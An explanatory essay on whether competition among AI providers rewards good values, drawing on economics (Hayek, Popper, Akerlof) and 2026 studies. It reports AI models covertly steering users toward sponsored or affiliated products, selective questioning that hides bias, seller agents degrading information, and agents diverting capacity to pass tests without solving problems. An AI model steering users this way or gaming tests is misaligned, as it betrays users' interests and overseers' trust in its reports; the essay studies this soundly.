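# When Competition Penalizes Wrong Values: Buyers, Voters and Deployers as Judges of AI Systems

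## What does it mean for competition to correct wrong values?

AI developers compete for customers. An old argument in economics and political philosophy holds that such competition corrects mistakes, because people drop a supplier that serves them badly, and its rivals grow in its place or learn from its failure. The argument is strongest for mistakes caused by a lack of skill. It is less clear that it applies when a capable system pursues a goal that the people relying on it would reject if they knew about it.

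Two hypothetical AI financial advisers show how competition can punish poor forecasting but miss self-serving advice. Each manages $100,000 for a client in a market that returns 7 per cent a year. The first forecasts badly, and its client earns 4 per cent. The second forecasts well enough to earn 8 per cent before charges, but it puts the money into its maker's own fund, which charges 0.9 per cent a year, when an equivalent fund elsewhere would charge 0.1 per cent. Its client earns 7.1 per cent. The first client sees returns below the market's on every annual statement and eventually leaves. The second sees returns above the market's and recommends the adviser to friends, because the statements don't show that the choice of fund will cost about $63,000 over twenty years.

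The bad forecaster makes an error of efficacy, and the steering adviser makes an error of value. Efficacy here means how well a system achieves its aims, and values means what its conduct in fact aims at and respects, however it describes itself. A client can detect an error of efficacy by comparing the adviser's poor results with what other advisers deliver. An error of value can go unnoticed when results are good, and it can also be profitable. The steering adviser's maker collects an extra $800 from that client in the first year alone, which it can spend on better forecasts or a lower advertised price. An equally skilled rival that does not steer lacks this income.

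Both kinds of error have real counterparts. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reviews audits of investment advice from large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In one audit, Ross and Lo found a weakness of efficacy: leading models relied on rules of thumb, basing a client's portfolio largely on how much risk the client said they could bear. For the other kind of error, *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) looks at the history of robo-advisers, automated services that turn a short questionnaire into a portfolio. Many of these services earn money from affiliated funds and from moving clients' idle cash into accounts that pay below-market interest. An affiliated fund may still be the right one for a given client, which is a large part of the difficulty.

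Companies also have trouble seeing the difference, even when they want to. They usually rely on A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a message to randomly chosen groups of users and keep the version that sells more. *TourMart* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI travel agents, points out that such a test can't distinguish a message that steers a traveller to a worse trip at a higher commission from one that finds the traveller a better trip, because both raise bookings.

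A company also can't count on customers to notice a problem. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a title from a real catalogue, a fifth of which had been randomly designated as sponsored. Of those who used a search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 per cent picked one. Of those who talked to an AI model instructed to promote the sponsored titles, 61.2 per cent did, and fewer than one in four of them reported any bias. Chat users were also more satisfied than search users. The study is weak evidence of harm, since a randomly sponsored book need not be worse, but it is much stronger evidence that customer feedback can fail to reveal bias, because a company watching its satisfaction scores would have found nothing to fix.

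### Why rivalry might correct mistakes

The case for competition as a corrector requires only modest assumptions about human judgement. In *From the archives*, an essay for *The Economist*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) argued that political theory should ask how to constitute a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, rather than who should rule, the question it had asked since Plato. The best answer he knew of was dismissal by majority vote, though he did not think that majorities are always, or even usually, right. The vote limits how much harm a bad government can do, and voters are at least partly qualified to cast it because they have lived with the government's effects.

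The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces these political views largely to his view of scientific method, in which knowledge grows because scientists put theories to tests that could refute them. An election tests a government in a similar way. Popper wrote that in a two-party system, a party that loses office tends to take the defeat seriously and re-examine its aims, whereas in a coalition no party bears clear responsibility and none feels much pressure to reform. Correction therefore depends on people being able to see who caused a bad outcome. This is often difficult with AI products, because one company's model runs inside another company's service and a dissatisfied customer may not know which company to blame.

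The economist Friedrich Hayek (2002) made a parallel argument about markets in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture. He observed that nobody would hold a contest if they already knew the winner, and argued that competition is likewise worthwhile because it reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know or use, such as which goods are scarce and who can make them most cheaply. A producer who has misjudged demand sees their plans fail and changes them. Hayek likened this to negative feedback, which is how a thermostat corrects a room that is too warm. Producers who would rather not change face what he called "a kind of impersonal coercion", because their income depends on imitating whoever does better.

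Both arguments can hold without wise choosers or well-meaning suppliers, but they require a feedback channel, a way for approval or rejection to reach a supplier and change its fortunes or its product. For a failure to affect the supplier this way, somebody has to recognize it as a failure.

### What wins need not be good

The standard objection is that competition selects for whatever people reward. Hayek conceded much of this. He said that markets pay people without regard to their merits and do not generally ensure that the ends most people think more important come before less important ones. He did not consider this a defect, because a market order has no common ranking of ends to serve. But the concession matters for anyone who hopes that competition will improve values. In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, Witt (2013) argued against Hayek that what competition discovers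 is of ambiguous worth to the common good.

*Asymmetric Information*, a textbook chapter on markets where sellers know more than buyers, illustrates the objection with rival firms that sell an insect repellent too weak to work. Buyers believe that it works. Competition lowers the price until the sellers make no profit from their deception, but the buyers still lose all the money they spend. Adding more rivals would not help them, because they would think a firm selling a stronger, more expensive repellent was charging too much. Low prices and thin margins are therefore poor evidence that a market serves its customers.

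AI systems already differ in ways that competition could act on, for better or worse. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to recommend one of two flights, under operator instructions that suggested favouring certain airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost nearly twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. Newer models have since replaced these. A traveller choosing between the two would want Claude, but a booking site that depends on commissions might well want Grok.

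### Who chooses, and what they can do

Much therefore depends on who chooses. A chooser here is anyone whose choice among rivals decides which of them prospers. A supplier is any rival competing for choosers, whether an AI developer, another kind of firm, a political party or a candidate. Buyers choose AI products for their own use. Voters choose the governments that make rules for AI. Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own operations or products, choose as principals. A principal has an agent acting on its behalf and can reward or replace that agent.

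These groups can want opposite things from the same system. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) describes a general-purpose assistant that shows shoppers alternatives, declines to invent availability and tells them when no product meets their needs. To a merchant, this looks like weak selling. If merchants decided which assistants survive, they would eliminate behavior that shoppers have good reason to want.

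In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman named two ways an unhappy chooser can respond: exit, which means taking one's business elsewhere, and voice, which means staying and complaining in the hope of improvement. He thought economists had been so taken with competition, which works through exit, that they had disregarded what voice can do. When customers cancel their subscriptions because they object to an AI's values, the developer learns that they have left but seldom why. A complaint includes the reason, but the developer can safely ignore it if nobody is about to leave. The steered client in the opening example neither leaves nor complains, because the client has noticed nothing to complain about.

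### Search, experience and credence

Economists classify the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson separated search qualities from experience qualities in 1970, and Darby and Karni added credence qualities in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* illustrates search qualities with clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and experience qualities with wine, which a buyer can judge only after drinking it. A buyer cannot judge a credence quality even after using the product. Car repair is the usual example. The owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

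A single product can have qualities of all these types. An AI adviser's subscription fee is a search quality, its forecasting skill is an experience quality (though luck makes the experience hard to interpret), and its loyalty is a credence quality. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes a similar claim about assistants in general, that over a long interaction users cannot reliably tell whether all the responses serve them or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged. The user may also have no loss to detect, because on the paper's account a developer that lets this conflict of interest shape the system has already breached a duty of loyalty, whether or not harm follows.

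An adviser can be disloyal without saying anything false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests a shopping assistant that asks mostly about the attribute on which a sponsored product excels. The shopper answers truthfully, the recommendation follows from the answers, and an attribute that the shopper values more never comes up. The test used simulated shoppers, so it shows how this practice can work but not how common it is. It suggests that a customer could read the whole conversation afterwards and find no fault in it.

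*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006) cites two studies that suggest human experts sell services their customers don't need. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations, and an American survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. But in the paper's model, competition keeps experts honest if customers are alike, if it is much cheaper for one expert to both diagnose and treat, and if customers can either verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable for too little treatment. Experts then do best by posting prices that give them no reason to prefer one treatment over another. An AI adviser that earns more from one fund than from another does have a reason to prefer one.

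### Five conditions

For choosers to correct a supplier's wrong values, five things have to hold.

1. Choosers care. They must prefer better values enough to give something up for them, such as money or convenience. This is easy when the chooser is the one being cheated and harder when the cost falls on strangers. Choosers can also be mistaken about what is right, in which case their caring pushes suppliers the wrong way.

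2. They can see. They need some value signal, meaning anything observable that bears on a supplier's values, however noisy. Sometimes a cheap defence exists: *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short added request from the user removed the pull of sponsorship in all twelve models it tested, with harmful sponsored products as the important exception. But only a user who already suspects steering would think to make the request.

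3. An alternative with better values exists. If every adviser steers, moving from one to another corrects nothing. Theorists have proposed a weaker requirement. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) assumes only that some non-negative weighting of the rival providers' goals approximates the user's own, so that no single provider has to share them.

4. They can switch. When Google restricted what extensions could do in its Chrome browser, Gamba and colleagues note, Firefox kept the older interface and ad blockers went on working there in full, but users who wanted them had to change browsers. Even free moves go unused. Investors who had previously held only shares stayed at one robo-adviser's default of 50 per cent.

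5. The correction comes in time. It has to arrive before the harm is done and while alternatives can still recover. In the cases that Gamba and colleagues studied, once companies had dismantled the technical basis for tools that served users, the loss proved hard to reverse.

Spam filtering, another of their cases, shows why these conditions should not be judged by results alone. Inboxes became much cleaner as large email providers took over the filtering. Over the same years, the organized capacity to challenge the filtering criteria collapsed, so users had fewer ways to object.

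The conditions can be met in part, and not every chooser has to meet them, because a supplier suffers once enough customers leave. How strongly choice then favours better values depends on how much weight choosers give those values relative to efficacy, and on how noisy the value signals are. But meeting one condition strongly does not make up for missing another. A client who cares deeply about loyalty and could move her savings in an afternoon will still stay with the steering adviser for twenty years if nothing prompts her to check the advice.

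Law can take some of this burden off choosers by forbidding the conflict of interest rather than relying on clients to detect it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment advisers, proposed extending its conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it, but the older duties of loyalty remain in force.

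## When does choice among rivals reward better values?

A small model can quantify how much it matters that choosers care about values and can see them. The model is an illustration, not a published result, and it ignores prices, learning and time.

Five suppliers compete for the same choosers. Each has some level of efficacy, e, and some level of values, v. The two are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A supplier with v = 1 therefore has values one standard deviation better than the average supplier's, by the choosers' own standards. Choosers give each supplier a score, S, and all of them pick the highest scorer. If they picked at random, the winner's expected v would be 0. If they saw v perfectly and cared about nothing else, it would be 1.163, the average of the largest of five draws from a standard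 normal distribution. For any other way of scoring,

winner's expected v = 1.163 × Cov(v, S) / sd(S)

The covariance, Cov(v, S), measures how closely the score follows values, and the standard deviation, sd(S), measures how much scores vary for any reason. The result is small when most of the variation in scores comes from something other than values, and negative when suppliers with worse values tend to score higher. Replacing v with e gives the winner's expected efficacy. In the table, n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

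| What choosers do | Score S | Winner's expected values | Winner's expected efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| See both qualities and care equally about them | e + v | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| See both but care little about values | e + 0.2v | 0.23 | 1.14 |
| See values through heavy noise and trust what they see | e + (v + 3n) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| See the same noisy signal and discount it to a tenth | e + 0.1(v + 3n) | 0.11 | 1.11 |
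| See a presentation that makes worse values look better | e − 0.5v + n | −0.39 | 0.78 |

Choosers who see everything and care equally about values and performance get a winner who is well above average on both. They don't get the supplier with the best values, because that supplier is often mediocre at the job. When choosers give values only a fifth of the weight, the winner's values drop to 0.23, even though nobody has deceived them. These choosers accept much worse values for slightly better performance, so values matter mostly when two suppliers perform about equally well.

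With heavy noise, luck contributes three times as much to the value signal's standard deviation as real differences between suppliers do. Choosers who take the signal at face value mostly reward luck, and their winner scores only 0.35 on both efficacy and values. Because nine tenths of the signal's variance is noise, sensible choosers would shrink it to a tenth of its face value before acting on it. They do much better overall because they choose almost entirely on efficacy, but their winner's score on values falls to 0.11. Although they care about values as much as efficacy, they reward values only half as strongly as choosers who care about values a fifth as much but see them clearly. Poor information can therefore make reasonable buyers who care about values look indifferent to them.

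In the last case, competition selects for worse values. This can happen if a supplier uses the proceeds of bad conduct to make its product more appealing, or if users prefer an assistant that flatters them. Adding rivals then makes the outcome worse. Going from five suppliers to ten raises the multiplier from 1.163 to 1.539, so the winner's expected values improve from 0.82 to 1.09 in the first case but worsen from −0.39 to −0.51 in the last.

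The model also assumes that efficacy and values are independent, which is favorable to competition. In practice one can come at the expense of the other. Income from steering, for instance, can pay for better forecasts. If such trade-offs give e and v a correlation of −0.3, choosers who score by e + 0.2v get a winner with expected values of −0.12, slightly worse than average, even though they have full information and prefer better values. Competition improves values in this market only if choosers give values more than 0.3 times the weight they give efficacy.

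### When good values cost money

If choosers can't see suppliers' values at all, the cost of having good values can drive the suppliers that have them out of the market. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) makes this argument with used cars. Sellers know whether their car is sound or a "lemon", but buyers don't, so buyers offer what a car of average quality is worth. That is less than a sound car is worth, so some owners of sound cars decide not to sell. The average quality of the cars on offer then falls, buyers lower their offers, and more sound cars leave the market.

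The same can happen to AI advisers. Suppose buyers would pay $40 a month for an adviser they knew to be loyal and $10 for one they knew to steer. A loyal adviser costs its maker $30 a month to run, and a steering one costs only $5 because commissions cover the rest. If half the advisers steer and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $25, which doesn't cover the cost of a loyal adviser. Once the loyal ones have left the market, buyers will pay at most $10 for the rest. Loyal advisers can cover their costs only if no more than a third of advisers steer. It is hard to keep the share that low, because at any given price a steering adviser earns $25 a month more than a loyal one, which attracts more of them.

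In Akerlof's model, buyers' suspicion pushes the price down. Loyal advisers would lose out even if buyers trusted them. Trusting buyers would pay up to $40 for any adviser, but a steering adviser could charge $29 and undercut every loyal one.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes this spiral for AI systems and tests how people behave in a market that contains lemons. Each of 330 participants faced 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and could either decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. Participants who saw only the systems' names picked lemons about as often as they would have by chance. They learned little over the 30 rounds, even though they found out after each decision whether it was correct. They overestimated the number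 of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. When nine of the ten systems were lemons, people without full information still handed over about a third of their decisions.

Some participants saw an accuracy label, which was an imperfect guide because a third of the lemons also had high scores. The label raised earnings when three or six of the systems were lemons, but made no clear difference when nine were.

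The researchers held prices fixed and simulated the sellers, so the experiment could not show good sellers leaving. It does suggest that real buyers react to average quality more weakly than buyers in Akerlof's model do, so a market full of lemons might keep many of its customers instead of collapsing. The task was also easier than judging values, because participants got prompt and accurate feedback on every decision, while a client whose adviser is steering them gets none.

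*Toolflation* (2026) comes closer to a full lemons market, with AI agents on both sides. Seller agents promoted vendors' software tools, and buyer agents chose among the tools but could not check the descriptions. In the worst-affected markets, the descriptions no longer contained any useful information, and buyers chose by position in the list. The most capable tool got less than a fifth of the choices, while tools that could answer almost nothing got between a quarter and two fifths. In milder markets, the sellers had the same incentives and instructions, and only their restraint protected buyers. An instruction to be accurate restrained sellers that ran on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But vendors write their agents' instructions, and a vendor that wants sales may well leave that one out.

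Bad values sometimes also cost a company money, and markets can then restrain them even if no customer sees them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agents pursue both the firm's profit and a score on the unauthorised task. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable at the margin, so the agents shift capacity back towards it.

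This discipline weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, because such a loss would cut profits without affecting the agents' test scores. The economy can then settle at either low or high diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameters, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly low diversion, but this is weak evidence about real firms. The mechanism also does not stop an adviser from steering clients into its maker's fund, because this raises the maker's profit.

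In some markets, competition leads firms to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which a provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of its spending. If so, the pressure to invest is weaker on the company that trains the model and has the most influence over its values.

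### Rivals with different biases

The best formal argument for competition does not require any provider to have good values. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, the computer scientist Natalie Collina and four co-authors prove that a user can do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, even if every provider's goals differ from hers. The result depends on how the providers' goals differ.

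One example is a doctor who consults AI models made by drug companies. Each model favours good treatment, other things being equal, but also favours its maker's drugs. A prescription for one company's drug is a lost sale for another, so if all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out in the average of the companies' goals, leaving the doctor's own goal.

The general form of this idea is the market alignment condition. It requires weights w₁, …, wₖ that are zero or positive and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

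|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a that the user might take and every state of the world y. In the example, a is the doctor's prescription and y is what the patient needs. The user's utility, u, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the outcome is for her, and U₁ to Uₖ are the utilities of the k providers. The error ε is the largest gap that remains between the weighted average and the user's utility. If ε is 0, the average reproduces her goals exactly, apart from a constant that has no effect on which action is best.

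For example, suppose the doctor gets a utility of 0.4 from prescribing the right drug and 0 from prescribing the wrong one. Companies A and B each get the same utility as she does, plus 0.6 whenever she prescribes their drug. Company A would therefore rather she prescribed its drug when it is wrong (0.6) than B's when it is right (0.4), and B likewise prefers its own drug. Both companies are badly misaligned with the doctor. But their average utility is 0.7 when she prescribes the right drug and 0.3 when she prescribes the wrong one. Subtracting 0.3 gives her utility exactly, so ε = 0.

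In the version of the game with the fewest assumptions, each provider first commits to a model. The user then works out how well she would do with each model and picks one to use from then on, as a hospital might sign a contract after a trial period. The providers she rejects still care about what she does.

Suppose that half of the patients need each drug and that both models always recommend their maker's product. The doctor can then do no better than guess. If she follows A's model, she is right half the time and company B averages 0.2. If B then offers an honest model, the doctor switches to it and prescribes correctly every time, and B's average rises to 0.7. If B later biases its advice towards its own drug, A can win the doctor over by offering an honest model. The game is in equilibrium only when the doctor gets honest advice, because otherwise at least one company can gain by changing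 its model alone.

The proof generalizes this reasoning. Suppose the user were doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. The market alignment condition implies that the weighted average of the providers' utilities would also be lower than it could be. At least one provider would then gain by offering the aligned model, which the user would choose, so this can't be an equilibrium. When the condition holds only approximately, her utility in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give her. The paper proves similar results for a user who consults every model before each decision, but these need further assumptions about what she can learn from a conversation.

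Providers with different biases are not enough if they ignore one another. The paper shows this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer when two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor gains from convictions, the lawyer gains from acquittals, and their utilities add up to the judge's, so the condition holds. But each plans as if the judge heard nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only that most defendants are guilty will convict anyway. The lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge acquits everyone the lawyer vouches for and gets two thirds of her verdicts right, the same share as if she had convicted everybody.

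### Tests of the condition

The same team tested whether suitable weights exist in three datasets. The first was 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS collection. The "user" was a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, instructed to judge like an ordinary person, and the 100 "providers" were the same model with reworded instructions. The best weighted combination of providers had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single provider. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the target was human viewers' average rating, and the reduction was about 71 per cent. A simple average of all the providers did worse on MovieLens than the best single one, so the improvement there depended on the weights.

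OpinionQA is the most realistic of the three. It contains Americans' answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys and nine language models' answers to the same questions. For samples of 50 respondents per survey, a weighted combination of models consistently matched individuals' answers better than the best single model did, and the fit generally improved with more models.

These results support the idea that a mixture of models can come closer to a person's views than any one of them, but they fall well short of confirming the condition. Rewording one prompt produces small variations around the right target, which is the easiest case for averaging, although the team got similar results with more varied personas, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst. The theorem also depends on the largest error over all actions and states, whereas the tests measured average error, and halving the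 average does not show that the largest error is small.

The team also simulated competition in small markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often did much better with two providers than with one. However, the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* reports that competition did not always help when the condition failed.

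### One model for everyone

The original theorem covers a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who disagree. The extension requires that each provider's goals split into separate parts for separate users, and that a weighted combination of the parts that concern a given user approximate her utility. If providers can tailor their models to each user, as chatbots with accounts and memory can, the guarantee holds for every user, measured against a perfectly aligned model that has only the information common to all the relevant providers.

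If each provider has to offer the same anonymous model to everyone, the guarantee can fail. For example, two users may both need a fact that two providers know. Provider 1 would like user 1 to learn it, but cares more that user 2 does not. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. With personalized models, each provider has reason to inform the user it favors, so both users learn the fact. With a single public model, informing one user informs the other. The providers can then both withhold the fact, and neither gains by changing course alone. Models whose weights anyone can download are anonymous in this sense, as are models accessed through an interface that keeps no record of the user.

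Personalization also protects existing users when a newcomer with unusual preferences joins the market. With an anonymous model, one new user can remove a guarantee that everyone else had. Anonymous models can restore it if providers can reveal everything they know and meet a stronger condition, that each provider's goals are a weighted combination of the users' goals. This condition is harder to satisfy. When Collina and colleagues treated demographic groups in OpinionQA as users, the error for the stronger condition was about 30 to 40 per cent larger than for the weaker one. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were consistently the hardest to approximate.

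Tailoring helps users in this theory because each user can judge what a provider offers her. When a user judges badly, a provider can just as easily tailor its model to exploit her mistakes.

### What the user has to know

Akerlof's argument and the theorems on market alignment reach opposite conclusions because they assume different things about what choosers know. Akerlof's buyers know the average quality of cars on the market but not the quality of the car they are considering. The theorems assume a user who knows how every provider's model will behave and can calculate what that behavior is worth to her. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* acknowledges that this assumption is highly stylized, and that the user must also form correct beliefs from the models' output.

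In the drug example, Company B gains from offering an honest model only because the doctor recognizes that it is honest. If honesty is a credence quality, the honest model wins no more business than the biased one, and B has no reason to offer it. A provider would do better to invest in seeming honest, especially if its users are as slow to notice bias as the e-book readers were.

A trial period helps, but it takes a lot of data. Suppose one model recommends the right drug for 90 per cent of patients and another for 85 per cent. By a standard statistical calculation, a doctor would have to follow roughly 700 patients with each model to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. She would also have to learn which drug was right for each patient. A hospital network might manage this, but most individual users could not.

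The theorems also assume that a provider can't change its model after the user has chosen. This is reasonable for the model itself, because training a new one is expensive. But a company can cheaply change the instructions that accompany a model. A customer who evaluated the product in March may be using something different by June, and would need to repeat the evaluation to find out.

### When every provider has the same bias

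Weights can cancel biases only if the biases differ. Suppose companies A and B both had a stake in drug A, and each gained 0.6 whenever the doctor prescribed it. Each would average 0.8 from a doctor who always prescribed drug A and 0.7 from one who always prescribed correctly. Neither would want to offer an honest model, and adding a hundred companies with the same stake would not change this. The smallest possible ε would be 0.3. An aligned model would give the doctor 0.4, and subtracting 2ε leaves −0.2, so the theorem would not guarantee her any benefit.

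The drug companies' biases differ because the companies are commercial rivals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* also considers developers who all try to match the user's goals but make random errors. The average of many such attempts would come close to those goals. By the paper's bound, for a problem with ten possible actions and ten states of the world, 415 providers are enough to keep the average's error to at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Well-chosen weights might achieve this with fewer, but only a handful of companies train leading models, and their errors would also have to be independent.

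Some evidence suggests that rival models' errors are not independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests several possible causes, including overlapping training data and similar methods of training on human feedback.

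The forecasting result is less striking than it looks, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even excellent forecasters who worked separately would have correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general point: conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically depending on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

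These studies also concern factual mistakes more than values. The flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, in which most models favoured the sponsored flight, are more relevant. The models were following similar instructions from a hypothetical operator, so the result is weak evidence of what their developers want. But it shows how all the models on a market could come to share a bias. If most businesses that deploy AI earn commissions, they will give similar instructions to whichever model they use, and a customer who switches will meet the same bias.

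### People outside the bargain

The theorems guarantee good outcomes only for users, judged by the users' own standards. A model that helps someone make a fake intimate image of another person may do exactly what its user wants, and rival providers would not win that user over by refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

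## Do buyers act on the values behind what they buy?

Buyers who care about outsiders can protect them by refusing harmful products, even ones that would serve the buyers well. In surveys, most people say they would do this and would pay extra to do so. Economists who watch people spend real money find the same concern, but weaker. The size of the difference matters to AI developers because their income depends on what customers actually buy.

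### Coffee with and without a label

In a 2006 survey of American coffee buyers, more than three quarters said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, which guarantees farmers a minimum price. More than half said they would pay at least a dollar extra. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) compares these answers with what shoppers did in 26 stores of a US grocery chain.

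The experiment used the two best-selling coffees in the stores' self-service bins. Both were Fair Trade certified, though little in the stores had drawn attention to it. For four weeks, half of the stores put a Fair Trade label on these bins, while the other half used a label of the same size and color that showed only the supplier's brand. Then the two groups swapped. Prices stayed the same throughout. The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two coffees by almost 10 per cent.

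Because the comparison label was just as eye-catching, the increase must have come from what the Fair Trade label meant. But it was small compared with what the survey answers suggested. The two coffees normally made up about 18 per cent of the bulk coffee sold, so a tenth more would bring them to about 20 per cent. They cost no more than similar coffees, yet most shoppers kept buying uncertified ones. Some probably preferred another flavor or missed a two-inch label. A few regulars may have already known about the certification, which is one reason the researchers treat their estimate as a lower bound. Even so, if three quarters of shoppers would really pay 50 cents more for certified coffee, far more of them should have switched when it cost no more.

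In a second test, all the stores displayed Fair Trade labels, and half of them at a time also charged an extra dollar a pound, with a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, which went from $11.99 to $12.99, held fairly steady. Sales of the cheaper one, which went from $10.99 to $11.99, fell by 30 per cent as shoppers switched to cheap unlabelled coffees. Even at the higher price, the stores' revenue from the cheaper coffee fell by about 24 per cent.

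Hainmueller and Hiscox found a similar split in 111 Banana Republic factory stores. Labels about fair labor standards raised sales of a more expensive women's item by 14 per cent and had no discernible effect on cheaper items. Both results suggest that the people who pay for values are mostly those who were not shopping on price. A supplier might earn a premium for good conduct only at the expensive end of a market.

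These shoppers also had an easier task than someone choosing an AI system. How a farmer was paid is a credence quality, meaning one that shoppers can't judge even after drinking the coffee. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that an independent certifier lets shoppers check it before buying.

### Paying to spare a stranger

A laboratory market lets researchers set both the harm and the cost of avoiding it. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) ran such markets in Switzerland and China for *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* An earlier version with the same title (Bartling and Weber, 2013) gives the details of the Swiss sessions.

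Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, who could not trade. Each seller offered one of two products and chose its price. Both products were worth 50 points to a buyer. The harmful one cost nothing to make but took 60 points, worth 15 Swiss francs, from a bystander. The harmless one cost 10 points to make. Trading lasted 24 rounds, one of which counted for payment. Buyers could not recognize a seller from one round to the next, so sellers could not build reputations.

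The harmless product made up 44 per cent of purchases, and its share stayed stable. If everyone had cared only about their own earnings, buyers would have bought only the harmful one. The harmless product also sold for more, and by the final rounds the difference was about 5 points, so buyers and sellers were splitting its extra production cost roughly equally.

The researchers then varied the market, adding two sellers in one version. In two others, buyers had to click a button to see which products were harmful. The click was free in one and cost one point in the other.

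| Swiss market | Purchases that harmed nobody | How often buyers looked |
|---|---|---|
| Six sellers, harm visible | 44% | Always shown |
| Eight sellers, harm visible | 54% | Always shown |
| Six sellers, harm hidden, free to look | 40% | 73% |
| Six sellers, harm hidden, one point to look | 40% | 42% |

None of the variations had a statistically significant effect on the share of harmless purchases. Stronger competition lowered prices without making buyers more callous, which counts against the idea that competition alone reduces concern for others.

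But more than half of purchases in the basic market still cost a stranger 15 francs, when avoiding this would have cost the buyer little more than one franc. The harmful product also stayed on the market, because buyers differed in what they chose and sellers of both products kept customers. In the model of five suppliers above, all choosers picked the same winner. This split is acceptable for a quality that affects only the buyer, such as an adviser's loyalty, because people who want a loyal adviser can have one. But when a product harms a third party, each careless purchase does its full damage even if other buyers are careful.

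Swiss and Chinese participants showed similar concern for others when they made individual choices outside a market, but the harmful product was significantly more common in the Chinese markets than in the Swiss ones. In both countries, people showed less concern for others as buyers than as individuals dividing money. Surveys of how much people care about an AI company's conduct may therefore poorly predict what they will buy, and the error may differ between countries.

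### Choosing not to know

Buyers in the Swiss markets didn't look about a quarter of the time, even when looking was free. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes how an earlier experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang isolated this behavior.

Each chooser picked between two options that also paid an anonymous second person. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the other person $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When choosers saw all the amounts, 74 per cent gave up a dollar and chose B.

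Other choosers saw only their own payments, $6 for A and $5 for B. They knew that the other person's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. Choosers could click a button to find out for free, but 44 per cent did not, and 86 per cent of those took the $6. Among people who clicked and found that A would pay the other person less, only a quarter chose it.

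This result has held up. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments of this type with 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when everyone received it. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the rate of avoidance varies widely, from 16 to 73 per cent across 14 studies.

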